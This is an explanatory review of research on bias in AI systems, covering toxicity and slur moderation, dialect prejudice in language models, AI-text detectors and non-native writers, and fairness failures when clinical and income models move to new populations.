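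On other tweets, the classifiers labelled AAE posts offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned ones, and they labelled posts by self-identified Black users offensive 1.5 times as often as posts by white users. Reading these gaps as bias requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues explicitly do, that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found bias in the same direction in 2019 with all five Twitter data sets they tried.

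Sap and colleagues also tested whether context would change the labels. They gave 1,351 tweets to online workers and asked whether each tweet could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw the estimated dialect, and some received instructions to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5 percent of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1 percent among workers who saw the dialect and 30.1 percent among those told to consider race. Only the race instructions significantly changed how many of these tweets workers found personally offensive, lowering the figure from 26.9 to 18.0 percent.

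So a fifth to a third of the "offensive" answers depended on a fact that the usual labelling task leaves out. The experiment doesn't show that the lower figures are right, since three quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that telling raters about an author's background can also feed their biases. Hiring raters of a particular race isn't enough either. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters' race did not affect how they rated AAE posts, but raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call such posts toxic.

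### Words that name a group

Training data can bias a classifier even when every label is correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines an early toxicity model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The model gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. Since just under 10 percent of all comments were toxic, roughly 58 percent of those containing the word were toxic. A five-word sentence containing "gay" gives the model little other evidence, so the model will score it near 0.58.

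To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They measured the result by filling sentence templates with a range of identity terms, producing 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. The total variation in false positive rates between terms fell by 29 percent. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not help, so the gain came from the choice of passages. On ordinary comments, the model's AUROC fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

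This correction reduced the disparity with almost no loss in overall performance, but it did not remove the disparity and covered only words that someone had thought to list. Dixon and colleagues also point out that the harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, it silences people who write about being gay. If moderators review the highest scores first and publish what they approve, the same people may see their comments appear sooner than other people's.

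### Quoting hate in order to oppose it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, and "'bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. The distinction matters for counterspeech, in which people answer hateful or false claims and often repeat them in the reply. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected pairs of posts, each a harmful statement and a reply that opposed it. The longest run of text shared by the two posts averaged 3.4 words, so the replies kept much of the alarming vocabulary while reversing its purpose.

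Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20 percent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and missed 37 percent of the real hate speech. GPT-4, the best model tested, flagged 9 percent of the replies and missed 20 percent of the hate speech. When tested on corrections of false claims about vaccines and similar subjects, GPT-4 flagged 10 percent as misinformation, and an older fake-news classifier flagged 98 percent.

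Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each reply used or mentioned the harmful words. GPT-4 flagged 15.8 percent of the replies it had misclassified on this question, compared with 4.5 percent of those it had classified correctly. The error rate also varied by topic. GPT-4 flagged 12 percent of replies to hate against Jews and 1 percent of replies to hate against women, and terms such as "mRNA" were common in the corrections it mistook for misinformation. Quotation marks, which human readers take as a sign that the writer is keeping a distance from the words, were associated with more errors. GPT-4 flagged 25 percent of the corrections that contained them and 10 percent of the rest, possibly because people quote the harshest language word for word.

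The researchers then tried explaining the distinction in GPT-4's instructions, giving the model examples, or doing both and having it reason step by step.

| Help given to GPT-4 | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hate caught | Corrections wrongly flagged | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Explanation | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
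| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

On a platform with 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 replies opposing them, the fullest version would wrongly flag 73 fewer replies but miss 24 more hateful posts. GPT-4 became better at telling the two apart because the text contained the evidence it needed. For example, a reply that calls a claim a medieval stereotype is clearly opposing that claim. Gligorić and colleagues caution that people could exploit such leniency by disguising harassment as counterspeech.

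### The same slur from two speakers

The text often gives no such clue when people use a slur that their own community has reclaimed as a word of pride or friendship. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) assembled 300 English-language posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (here the slur against gay people) and the b-word. The 21 annotators came from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities that these words target. They judged whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, once as if the author belonged to the targeted group and once as if the author did not.

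Annotators' answers about the n-word depended heavily on who they imagined had written the post. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's identity-attack score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. The average gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author, so Perspective in effect scored every author as an outsider. It never scored a post containing the n-word below 0.40, and because it received only the text, no tuning could have made it score the same post differently for the two authors. For the b-word, the gap was slightly smaller when annotators imagined a woman (0.18) than when they imagined an outsider (0.22), and for the f-word it was almost the same for an outsider (0.30) and an insider (0.31).

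Annotators who shared an identity also disagreed with one another. Chance and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When annotators judged whether a slur was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the group, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Based on interviews, the researchers linked the differences to family, upbringing and personal history with the word.

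### An audit of nine moderation systems

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran the same 300 posts through eight systems built on language models, with Perspective as a baseline because platforms have to replace it. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and a small model listed in the audit as WildChat. The other four were moderation products: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. At least five annotators from the relevant community had labelled each post, and Chance and Chang treated the majority view, reclaimed or derogatory, as the correct answer. About 59 percent of the posts counted as reclaimed.

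The main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For all slurs together, Chance and Chang found that kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the systems. For example, if the community calls 59 of 100 posts reclaimed and a model randomly labels 50 of the 100 as reclaimed, they would agree on about 50 posts, because 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they agreed on 65 posts, kappa would be (0.65 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.30. If they agreed on 45, it would be −0.10. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04.

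As a group, purpose-built moderation products did no better than general models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful. LlamaGuard 3 put both kinds of post in its hate category in the great majority of cases. Omni-Moderation gave high hate or harassment scores to many reclaimed posts and near-zero hate scores to many derogatory uses of the b-word.

WildGuard's result is partly due to the portability problem that Selbst and colleagues described. Its developers built it to catch harmful requests to chatbots, so Chance and Chang had to count its "harmful request" flag as a "derogatory" label. The developers are therefore less to blame than a platform would be if it used the tool on ordinary posts.

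The figures for the n-word are less reliable because the answer key is a majority vote among annotators who agreed no better than chance. Even a thoughtful member of the community might score close to zero against it. The systems did best on the slur where the annotators agreed most and worst where they agreed least, so some of the difference between slurs probably comes from the key. The annotators had also assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models no information about the author. Neither problem explains WildGuard's failure, since a system that flags everything would fail against any key that contained reclaimed posts.

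All eight language-model systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit describes products that a platform might still be running but does not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Chance and Chang print both prompts, so repeating the test on newer models would be easy.

### Why definitions helped some systems and hurt others

Many platforms now write their moderation policy as instructions to a language model, so an obvious remedy is to explain reclaimed language in those instructions. Chance and Chang tried a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and described eight contexts where a slur can appear, such as quotation and sarcasm. In it, they also told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community.

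They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of posts a system calls reclaimed that really are with the share of reclaimed posts it finds. F1 is twice the product of these two shares divided by their sum. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not benefit because their policies are fixed in training.

The models' written reasons suggest why the effect was so uneven. Without definitions, the reasons cited features of the post, such as emoji, hashtags or a playful tone. With definitions, they repeated the prompt's vocabulary whichever label the model chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in the reasons for labeling an n-word post derogatory. The definitions supplied criteria but no new facts about a particular post, and a model can state that a post meets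 or fails a criterion without further analysis of the post.

The prompt did add the assumption about the author, which should push answers towards "reclaimed". For a model that had been flagging too much, this corrects more mistakes than it causes, and Gemma 2's changes were mostly right for all three slurs. Llama 3 and WildChat changed their labels about as often, but mostly for the worse. WildChat seems to have been unable to handle the prompt. Its accuracy at naming the context of a slur fell from 28 to 5 percent, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing evenly among eight options, because it used only three of them. Chance and Chang attribute the effects to the definitions, but their design can't separate these from the assumption about the author. A better test would add the definitions and the assumption one at a time.

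A test of ShieldGemma shows how a classifier's score can improve without better judgment. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. When researchers added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For posts containing the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, the drop was larger for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

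F1 can rise this much even if a program can't tell reclaimed posts from others. If 59 percent of posts are reclaimed, a program that labels a random 36 percent of posts as reclaimed will have an F1 of about 0.45. Labeling a random 70 percent would raise its F1 to about 0.64, and labeling every post as reclaimed would raise it to 0.74. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, which were the majority, so flagging fewer posts of every kind would have raised its score. On a platform where most uses of a slur are abusive, the same change would mainly let abuse through.

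### Judgments about the speaker

Dialect can also affect the traits a model associates with a person. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE and their translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability that a language model assigned to continuations such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

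Across 12 models, the adjectives most strongly linked to African American English (AAE) were overwhelmingly negative. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers named African Americans openly, its top five included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". Further checks suggested that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar couldn't explain the pattern.

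In hypothetical decisions, the models matched speakers of African American English (AAE) with less prestigious jobs. The occupations most associated with AAE included cook, soldier and guard, while the least associated included psychologist, professor and economist. In mock trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time for AAE and 62.1 percent for standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for AAE and 22.8 percent for standard English.

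The task was artificial, since no court decides a case on a single tweet and conviction rates were above 60 percent for both dialects. The percentages also pool the translated pairs with a second set of unrelated tweets, which may differ in topic as well as dialect, though Hofmann and colleagues report similar results for both sets. The experiment is good evidence that dialect alone can shift a model's judgment, but much weaker evidence of how large the shift would be in real hiring, where the model's input would also include qualifications and experience.

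Larger models understood African American English (AAE) better and were less prejudiced when race was named, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, reduced the prejudice in what models said openly about race but had no clear effect on their hidden prejudice. A company that tested its model only by asking about racial groups would have concluded that the prejudice was nearly gone.

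Later work extended the method to German. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found negative associations and biased decisions in every model they tested. Describing someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the model dialect text. This is the reverse of the American pattern, perhaps because developers have worked harder to suppress open prejudice about race than about regional speech.

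### Human writing labelled as machine writing

Detectors of AI-written text can make honest writers with limited English look dishonest. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled about 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few such errors on essays by American eighth-graders. All seven mislabelled the same 18 TOEFL essays, so a teacher who checked one detector's result with another could easily have had the error confirmed.

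Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, but so does the writing of someone with a small vocabulary. To test whether limited vocabulary explained the false positives, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays. The false positive rate fell to about 12 percent, which means the detectors flagged the students' unaided writing more often than the versions ChatGPT had edited.

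The bias is avoidable in at least some settings. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors from a large, carefully chosen sample of essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. However, they were tested on the same kind of essay they were trained on, and a teacher who buys a general product can't count on that match.

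### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

One response to findings like Hofmann's is to make models ignore identity. That would suit a hiring tool that marks down speakers of a dialect, but it would prevent a moderation system from recognizing a reclaimed slur. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness sometimes requires telling groups apart. It found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded treating groups identically.

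Their own benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In half the questions, the groups differ in a way that matters. One legal question asks which headpiece a shop with a no-headwear rule could refuse to let an applicant wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a Google model that advised that a synagogue must treat Catholic and Jewish applicants for rabbi alike.

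The benchmark has two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference between groups that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus the number of questions where the model wrongly indicates a difference. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that picks the right group in all 1,000 questions with a difference, but also indicates a difference in all 1,000 without one, scores 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness.

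Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Common instructions to avoid bias made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences made the models report differences where there were none. As with ShieldGemma, the prompt changed the models' general tendency but did not make them better at telling cases apart.

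The argument is strongest for the four sets of questions that have factual answers, such as those on law and religious demographics. The other four depend on disputed value judgments, such as whether employers should make special efforts to recruit from underrepresented groups. Someone who rejects those judgments could fairly reject the scores. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose. The scenarios do not include reclaimed slurs, and four of the eight sets are explicitly about the United States.

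### Small samples and missing threads

Several of the most striking figures come from small samples. With 100 posts per slur, a measured rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Gligorić and colleagues report a 5-point margin for GPT-4's 8.9 percent error rate on counterspeech, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 percent. Chance and colleagues also picked posts that another classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic, which leaves out the middle of the range. A platform can't use their results to estimate what share of its own removals are mistaken. Their annotators came from networks of AI researchers, and they don't claim that these annotators represent the wider communities.

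Most of these tests also remove the conversation around a post. Two annotators labelled a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways, because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other as nonsense. Perspective gave a high score to a post that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. Neither the annotators nor the systems received the thread, the poster's earlier posts or the replies, all of which a platform could look up. The measured error rates therefore apply to moderation from text alone. A system that used the thread might do much better, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

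Information about a post's author is harder to supply. A platform would have to ask users about their race or sexuality, or guess it from their behaviour, and abusers could falsely claim to belong to the group they target. Using the surrounding thread is less risky, and the thread often shows how the people addressed took the post.

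## Tests that move a model to a different population

Researchers can test how well a model works on a new population before anyone acts on its scores. They train it on records from one place, apply it to records from another where the outcomes are already known, and compare its scores with those outcomes. These tests measure domain shift directly. They also let researchers report accuracy and fairness separately, which matters because either can decline without the other.

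### From Stanford to the veterans' hospitals

The population that supplies the training data is called the source, and the new one is the target. Researchers train a model on most of the source data and score it on the rest. They then apply the model, unchanged, to the target. They also train a new model on part of the target data and score it on the remainder, because a poor result from the first model could mean only that the outcome is harder to predict in the target. Researchers repeat each measurement for subgroups, such as men and women, to see whether the gaps between them change.

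Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, took all of these steps with a model that predicts prolonged opioid use, defined as a new opioid prescription 90 to 180 days after surgery. The source population was 41,929 surgical patients at Stanford, of whom 14.7 percent had prolonged opioid use. The target population was 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans, and the rate there was 34.3 percent.

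AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 among the veterans, but a model retrained on veterans reached 0.82, so the original model missed much of the predictive information in the veterans' records. The retrained model had nearly ten times as much training data, which may account for some of the difference.

At Stanford the model ranked patients equally well in every subgroup. Among veterans, AUROC was 0.63 for patients who had received opioids in the year before surgery and 0.68 for those who had not. It was 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for others, and 0.69 for patients with severe additional illnesses and 0.71 for those with mild ones. Retraining raised AUROC in most subgroups, but the gaps by earlier opioid use and by severity of illness remained. The smallest gaps may also have existed at Stanford and gone undetected, because the test there had only 8,301 patients.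 The veterans' test was large enough for a difference of 0.01 to be statistically significant.

Naderalvojoud and colleagues also estimated net benefit, which measures whether acting on the scores would do more good than harm. For a threshold t, it is:

net benefit = share correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged × t/(1 − t)

A doctor who acts at a risk of 20 percent accepts four false alarms for each real case, so net benefit at that threshold subtracts a quarter of a real case for each false alarm. Among patients with earlier opioid use, the threshold at which treating everyone has zero net benefit rose from about 20 percent at Stanford to about 50 percent among veterans. This threshold always equals the share of patients who go on to prolonged use, whatever the model does, so the rise mostly reflects the fact that about half of these veterans did. Naderalvojoud and colleagues instead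 treat it as a sign that the model serves these patients less well.

### Income models across state lines

Large gaps also appear when the training and test data come from the same country and survey. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, used 2019 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained 51 simple regression models, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico, and tested each on the other 50 places. They also trained a national model, leaving out whichever state they were about to test. For each model, they compared the false positive and false negative rates for white people with those for Black people and for everyone else.

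About 51 percent of the people in the Maryland data earned more than $50,000, compared with 28 percent in Mississippi and 12 percent in Puerto Rico. The local models generally had larger racial gaps than the national one, and their results varied more. California's model was among those that worked best in other places, but in a typical new state its false positive rates for Black and white people still differed by 8.1 percentage points and its false negative rates by 12.8 points.

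Puerto Rico's model appeared to be one of the fairest on false negatives, but only because it missed nearly everyone with a high income, which left little difference between groups.

Ghodsi and colleagues then repeated the test with fairness-aware training. They reweighted the examples to balance race and income, and they penalized the model for predictions that depended on race. The gaps shrank but did not disappear. In the local models, the gap for the "everyone else" group had already been larger than the Black–white gap, and the difference between the two grew. The national model still had unusually large Black–white gaps in six states, including Missouri, Montana and Iowa.

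Sample size complicates the comparison. California supplied 197,193 records and Wyoming 3,154, and Montana's data included only 20 Black people. A model trained on one state's data may do badly elsewhere because it had too few examples, not because that state is unusual. The published charts show racial gaps in the states each model was moved to but not in its home state, so readers can't tell how much the move added.

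Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that an institution could predict trouble by measuring how similar two places' data are. They report that the national model tended to be fairer in states that resembled the country as a whole. The three states they single out in a summary do not fit this pattern. North Carolina, the state most similar to the others, has a combined error-rate gap of 0.35. Massachusetts, the least similar, has 0.30, and Idaho, in the middle, has 0.17.

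### Why a fair model stops being fair

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tried to explain such failures as well as measure them. They trained one model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They trained another to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, using data from general intensive-care units at a Boston hospital, and tested it on the same hospital's cardiac units.

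| Largest difference in accuracy between groups, in percentage points | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, by age | 1.05 | 12.86 |
| Intensive care, by sex | 1 | 2.7 |
| Intensive care, by age | about 7 | about 7 |
| Intensive care, by age, after a fairness correction | 0.8 | 11.4 |

The age gap in intensive care stayed the same size, but patients aged 45 to 64, who were among those the model served worse in the general units, were served better in the cardiac units. The correction in the last row adjusted the model's outputs to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. It worked almost perfectly at the source but left the target with a larger gap than it would have had without the correction.

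To find the reason, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the skin example, age and sex influence which condition a person has, and all three influence what the photograph looks like. Any of these factors and effects can differ in a new place, so the researchers tested them one at a time. To check whether the conditions had changed, for example, they first reweighted the two sets of patients to match on age and sex, so that any remaining difference in conditions could not come from those two factors.

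The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex. The images differed even among similar patients with the same condition, partly because some Colombian cases included more photographs. Schrouff and colleagues call this combination of changes a compound shift. Asiaee and Aryan's guarantee that equalized odds still holds when base rates change did not apply, because the images had changed too.

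In intensive care, the problem probably came from missing context. The model's 59,351 inputs did not include the reason for a patient's admission, which affects treatment, test results and length of stay, and differs between general and cardiac units.

The diagnosis depends on the graph, which Schrouff and colleagues drew from assumptions and describe as illustrative. Their tests can also miss a real change when the target sample is small, so a hospital can use them to find problems but not to prove that nothing has changed.

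### Reading the hospital instead of the lungs

A model can also learn to recognize where a record came from and use that as a substitute for the condition. The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 percent of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent were. They used a third set from Indiana, with a rate of 1.0 percent, to test the model on outside data.

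A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because the model could raise it substantially by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the images showed, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

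This figure follows from the base rates. About 91 percent of pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. If we pick one case and one non-case at random, the case comes from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH about 73 percent of the time. In another 25 percent of pairs, both come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right, which brings the total to about 0.86.

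A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the image to indicate left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether a difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals caused the model to use this shortcut. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall rate at 5 percent.

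| Pneumonia rate in training data, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did about as well in Indiana as on its home population when the rates were equal, but when they were unequal, it seemed better on its home population and did worse in Indiana.

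Models trained on one hospital alone showed no significant loss in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop. The model trained on all the original data from both hospitals scored 0.815 there, higher than either single-hospital model. Pooling the data had made the model look better than it was, but had not clearly made it worse. Part of the difference in base rates also came from the Mount Sinai labels, which counted reports as positive even if they mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

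Later studies found the same problem in other kinds of medical data. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, used 13 data sets that included X-rays, heart recordings and doctors' notes. They scrambled the order of the pixels, readings or letters in each record, which makes it meaningless to a doctor, and trained models on the result. These models still averaged an AUROC of 0.73 on scrambled data from the hospitals that supplied their training data. On scrambled data from other hospitals they averaged 0.52, close to chance, so the clues they had learned were specific to the original hospitals. Models trained on the intact data averaged 0.87 at the original hospitals and 0.68 at others.

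Ong Ly and colleagues propose predicting a model's score elsewhere by subtracting the scrambled model's advantage over chance from the normal model's score. The predictions were 0.04 too low on average, but for one set of heart recordings the predicted score was 0.52 and the actual score was 0.70. Some models needed little correction. One chest X-ray model scored 0.79 at its original hospital and 0.77 at another.

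A model can lose accuracy even without moving to a new institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 X-ray model scored 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

A model's accuracy carries over to new populations more reliably than its fairness does. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of chest X-ray models on data from Boston and tested them on five other datasets. The models that were most accurate in Boston tended to be most accurate elsewhere. The researchers also examined fairness for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere,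 and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

Yang and colleagues also traced the cause of one gap between men and women. A model trained at Stanford to recognize healthy X-rays mislabeled sick men and sick women as healthy at about the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, creating a gap of about 3 points.

Researchers tested a way to choose a model when no outside data are available. They measured how easily a second program could recover patients' age, sex or race from each model's internal representation of an image. Choosing the model that revealed the least of this information led to smaller gaps between patient groups at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at its original site.

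### Preparing for a setting nobody has tested

Another approach is to give the model only features whose relationship to the outcome should stay the same in the new population. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu from a person's temperature, age group and exposure to the virus. Clinicians take temperatures at one site and patients report their own at another, so the same reading means different things. The sites also serve different proportions of children. Exposure and age cause flu in the same way at both sites, so a model that uses only those two features should give equally valid risk estimates at both.

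Dropping temperature from the model discards a useful symptom and doesn't make the model fair. In a simulation, the model without temperature kept its accuracy as the sites grew more different, but its error rates differed more between age groups than the ordinary model's did. Adding a fairness constraint during training fixed this and kept the accuracy stable.

The method needs no data from the new site, but the designer must know the causal graph and which parts of it will change. The method also does not allow for direct changes in the outcome, such as a flu epidemic at one site that age and exposure do not explain. Schrouff and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot be used for their skin model, since the conditions themselves changed in frequency. In their intensive-care example, the move affected so much that the method would have left no usable features. Selecting features also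 makes little sense for photographs, where each feature is a pixel.

A designer who doesn't know what will change can instead ask how bad things could get. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, consider every population within a chosen distance of the available data and calculate the largest fairness gap that any of them could produce. In the simplest version, each person's features may move by at most a distance δ. Only people within δ of the model's decision boundary can then receive a different decision, which gives an upper limit:

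worst gap ≤ observed gap + (share of people within δ of the boundary) / (share of people in the smaller comparison group)

Suppose an auditor compares true positive rates, so that the comparison groups are the sick people in each community. The observed gap is 2 percentage points, and 1 percent of all people are within δ of the boundary. If the smaller comparison group makes up 25 percent of the data, the gap can't exceed 6 points. If it makes up 5 percent, the limit is 22 points, which is too loose to offer much assurance. Assurance is therefore harder to give to smaller groups, who often have the most reason to want it.

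The auditor has to choose δ, but the original data don't show how different the new setting will be. The method also assumes that the labels and group memberships are correct and that each group's size and base rate stay the same, so no choice of δ covers a rise in prolonged opioid use from 14.7 to 34.3 percent.

*When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks on real tabular data in which standard models were consistently at least as accurate in new settings as methods designed for changing populations. It suggests this is because most features in such data are causes of the outcome (as exposure is for flu) rather than effects of it (as fever is). The benchmarks measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the specialized methods are fairer.

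### What old records leave out

A model may pass all of these tests and still be useless. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled with the condition show the tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would perform well at any hospital that treats the condition the same way. But in an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated with a tube yet.

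The largest gap in the evidence is how staff would respond to the models' output. A surgeon who sees a high opioid score might arrange a follow-up call, prescribe fewer pills or leave a patient in pain. The veterans' records cannot show which, because no surgeon saw the scores. The difference between an AUROC of 0.63 for one group and 0.68 for another may not matter if doctors ignore the scores, but it may matter a great deal if they follow them only for certain patients. Doctors also have information the model lacks, such as the symptoms that a pneumonia diagnosis requires in addition to an X-ray. A radiologist might therefore catch many of the model's errors, or might trust the model and stop checking for them.

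Schrouff and colleagues suggest running a model on current patients without letting its scores affect their care. This would reveal changes that old records miss, but not how staff respond to the scores. Researchers can learn that only by studying models that staff already use, as they have done with sepsis warnings in hospitals.

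## Prediction systems observed in hospitals

Outsiders can rarely compare a commercial system's scores with what later happened to the people it scored, but researchers have done so for two products that many American hospitals use. One, which selects patients for extra care, gave white patients the same scores as Black patients who were considerably sicker. The other warns staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and its accuracy depended heavily on the hospital and on how researchers defined the disease.

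### Sicker patients with the same score

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for people with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive because they provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so hospitals use software to decide whom to offer a place. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, objective and scores of one widely used product at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records.

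The product used each patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

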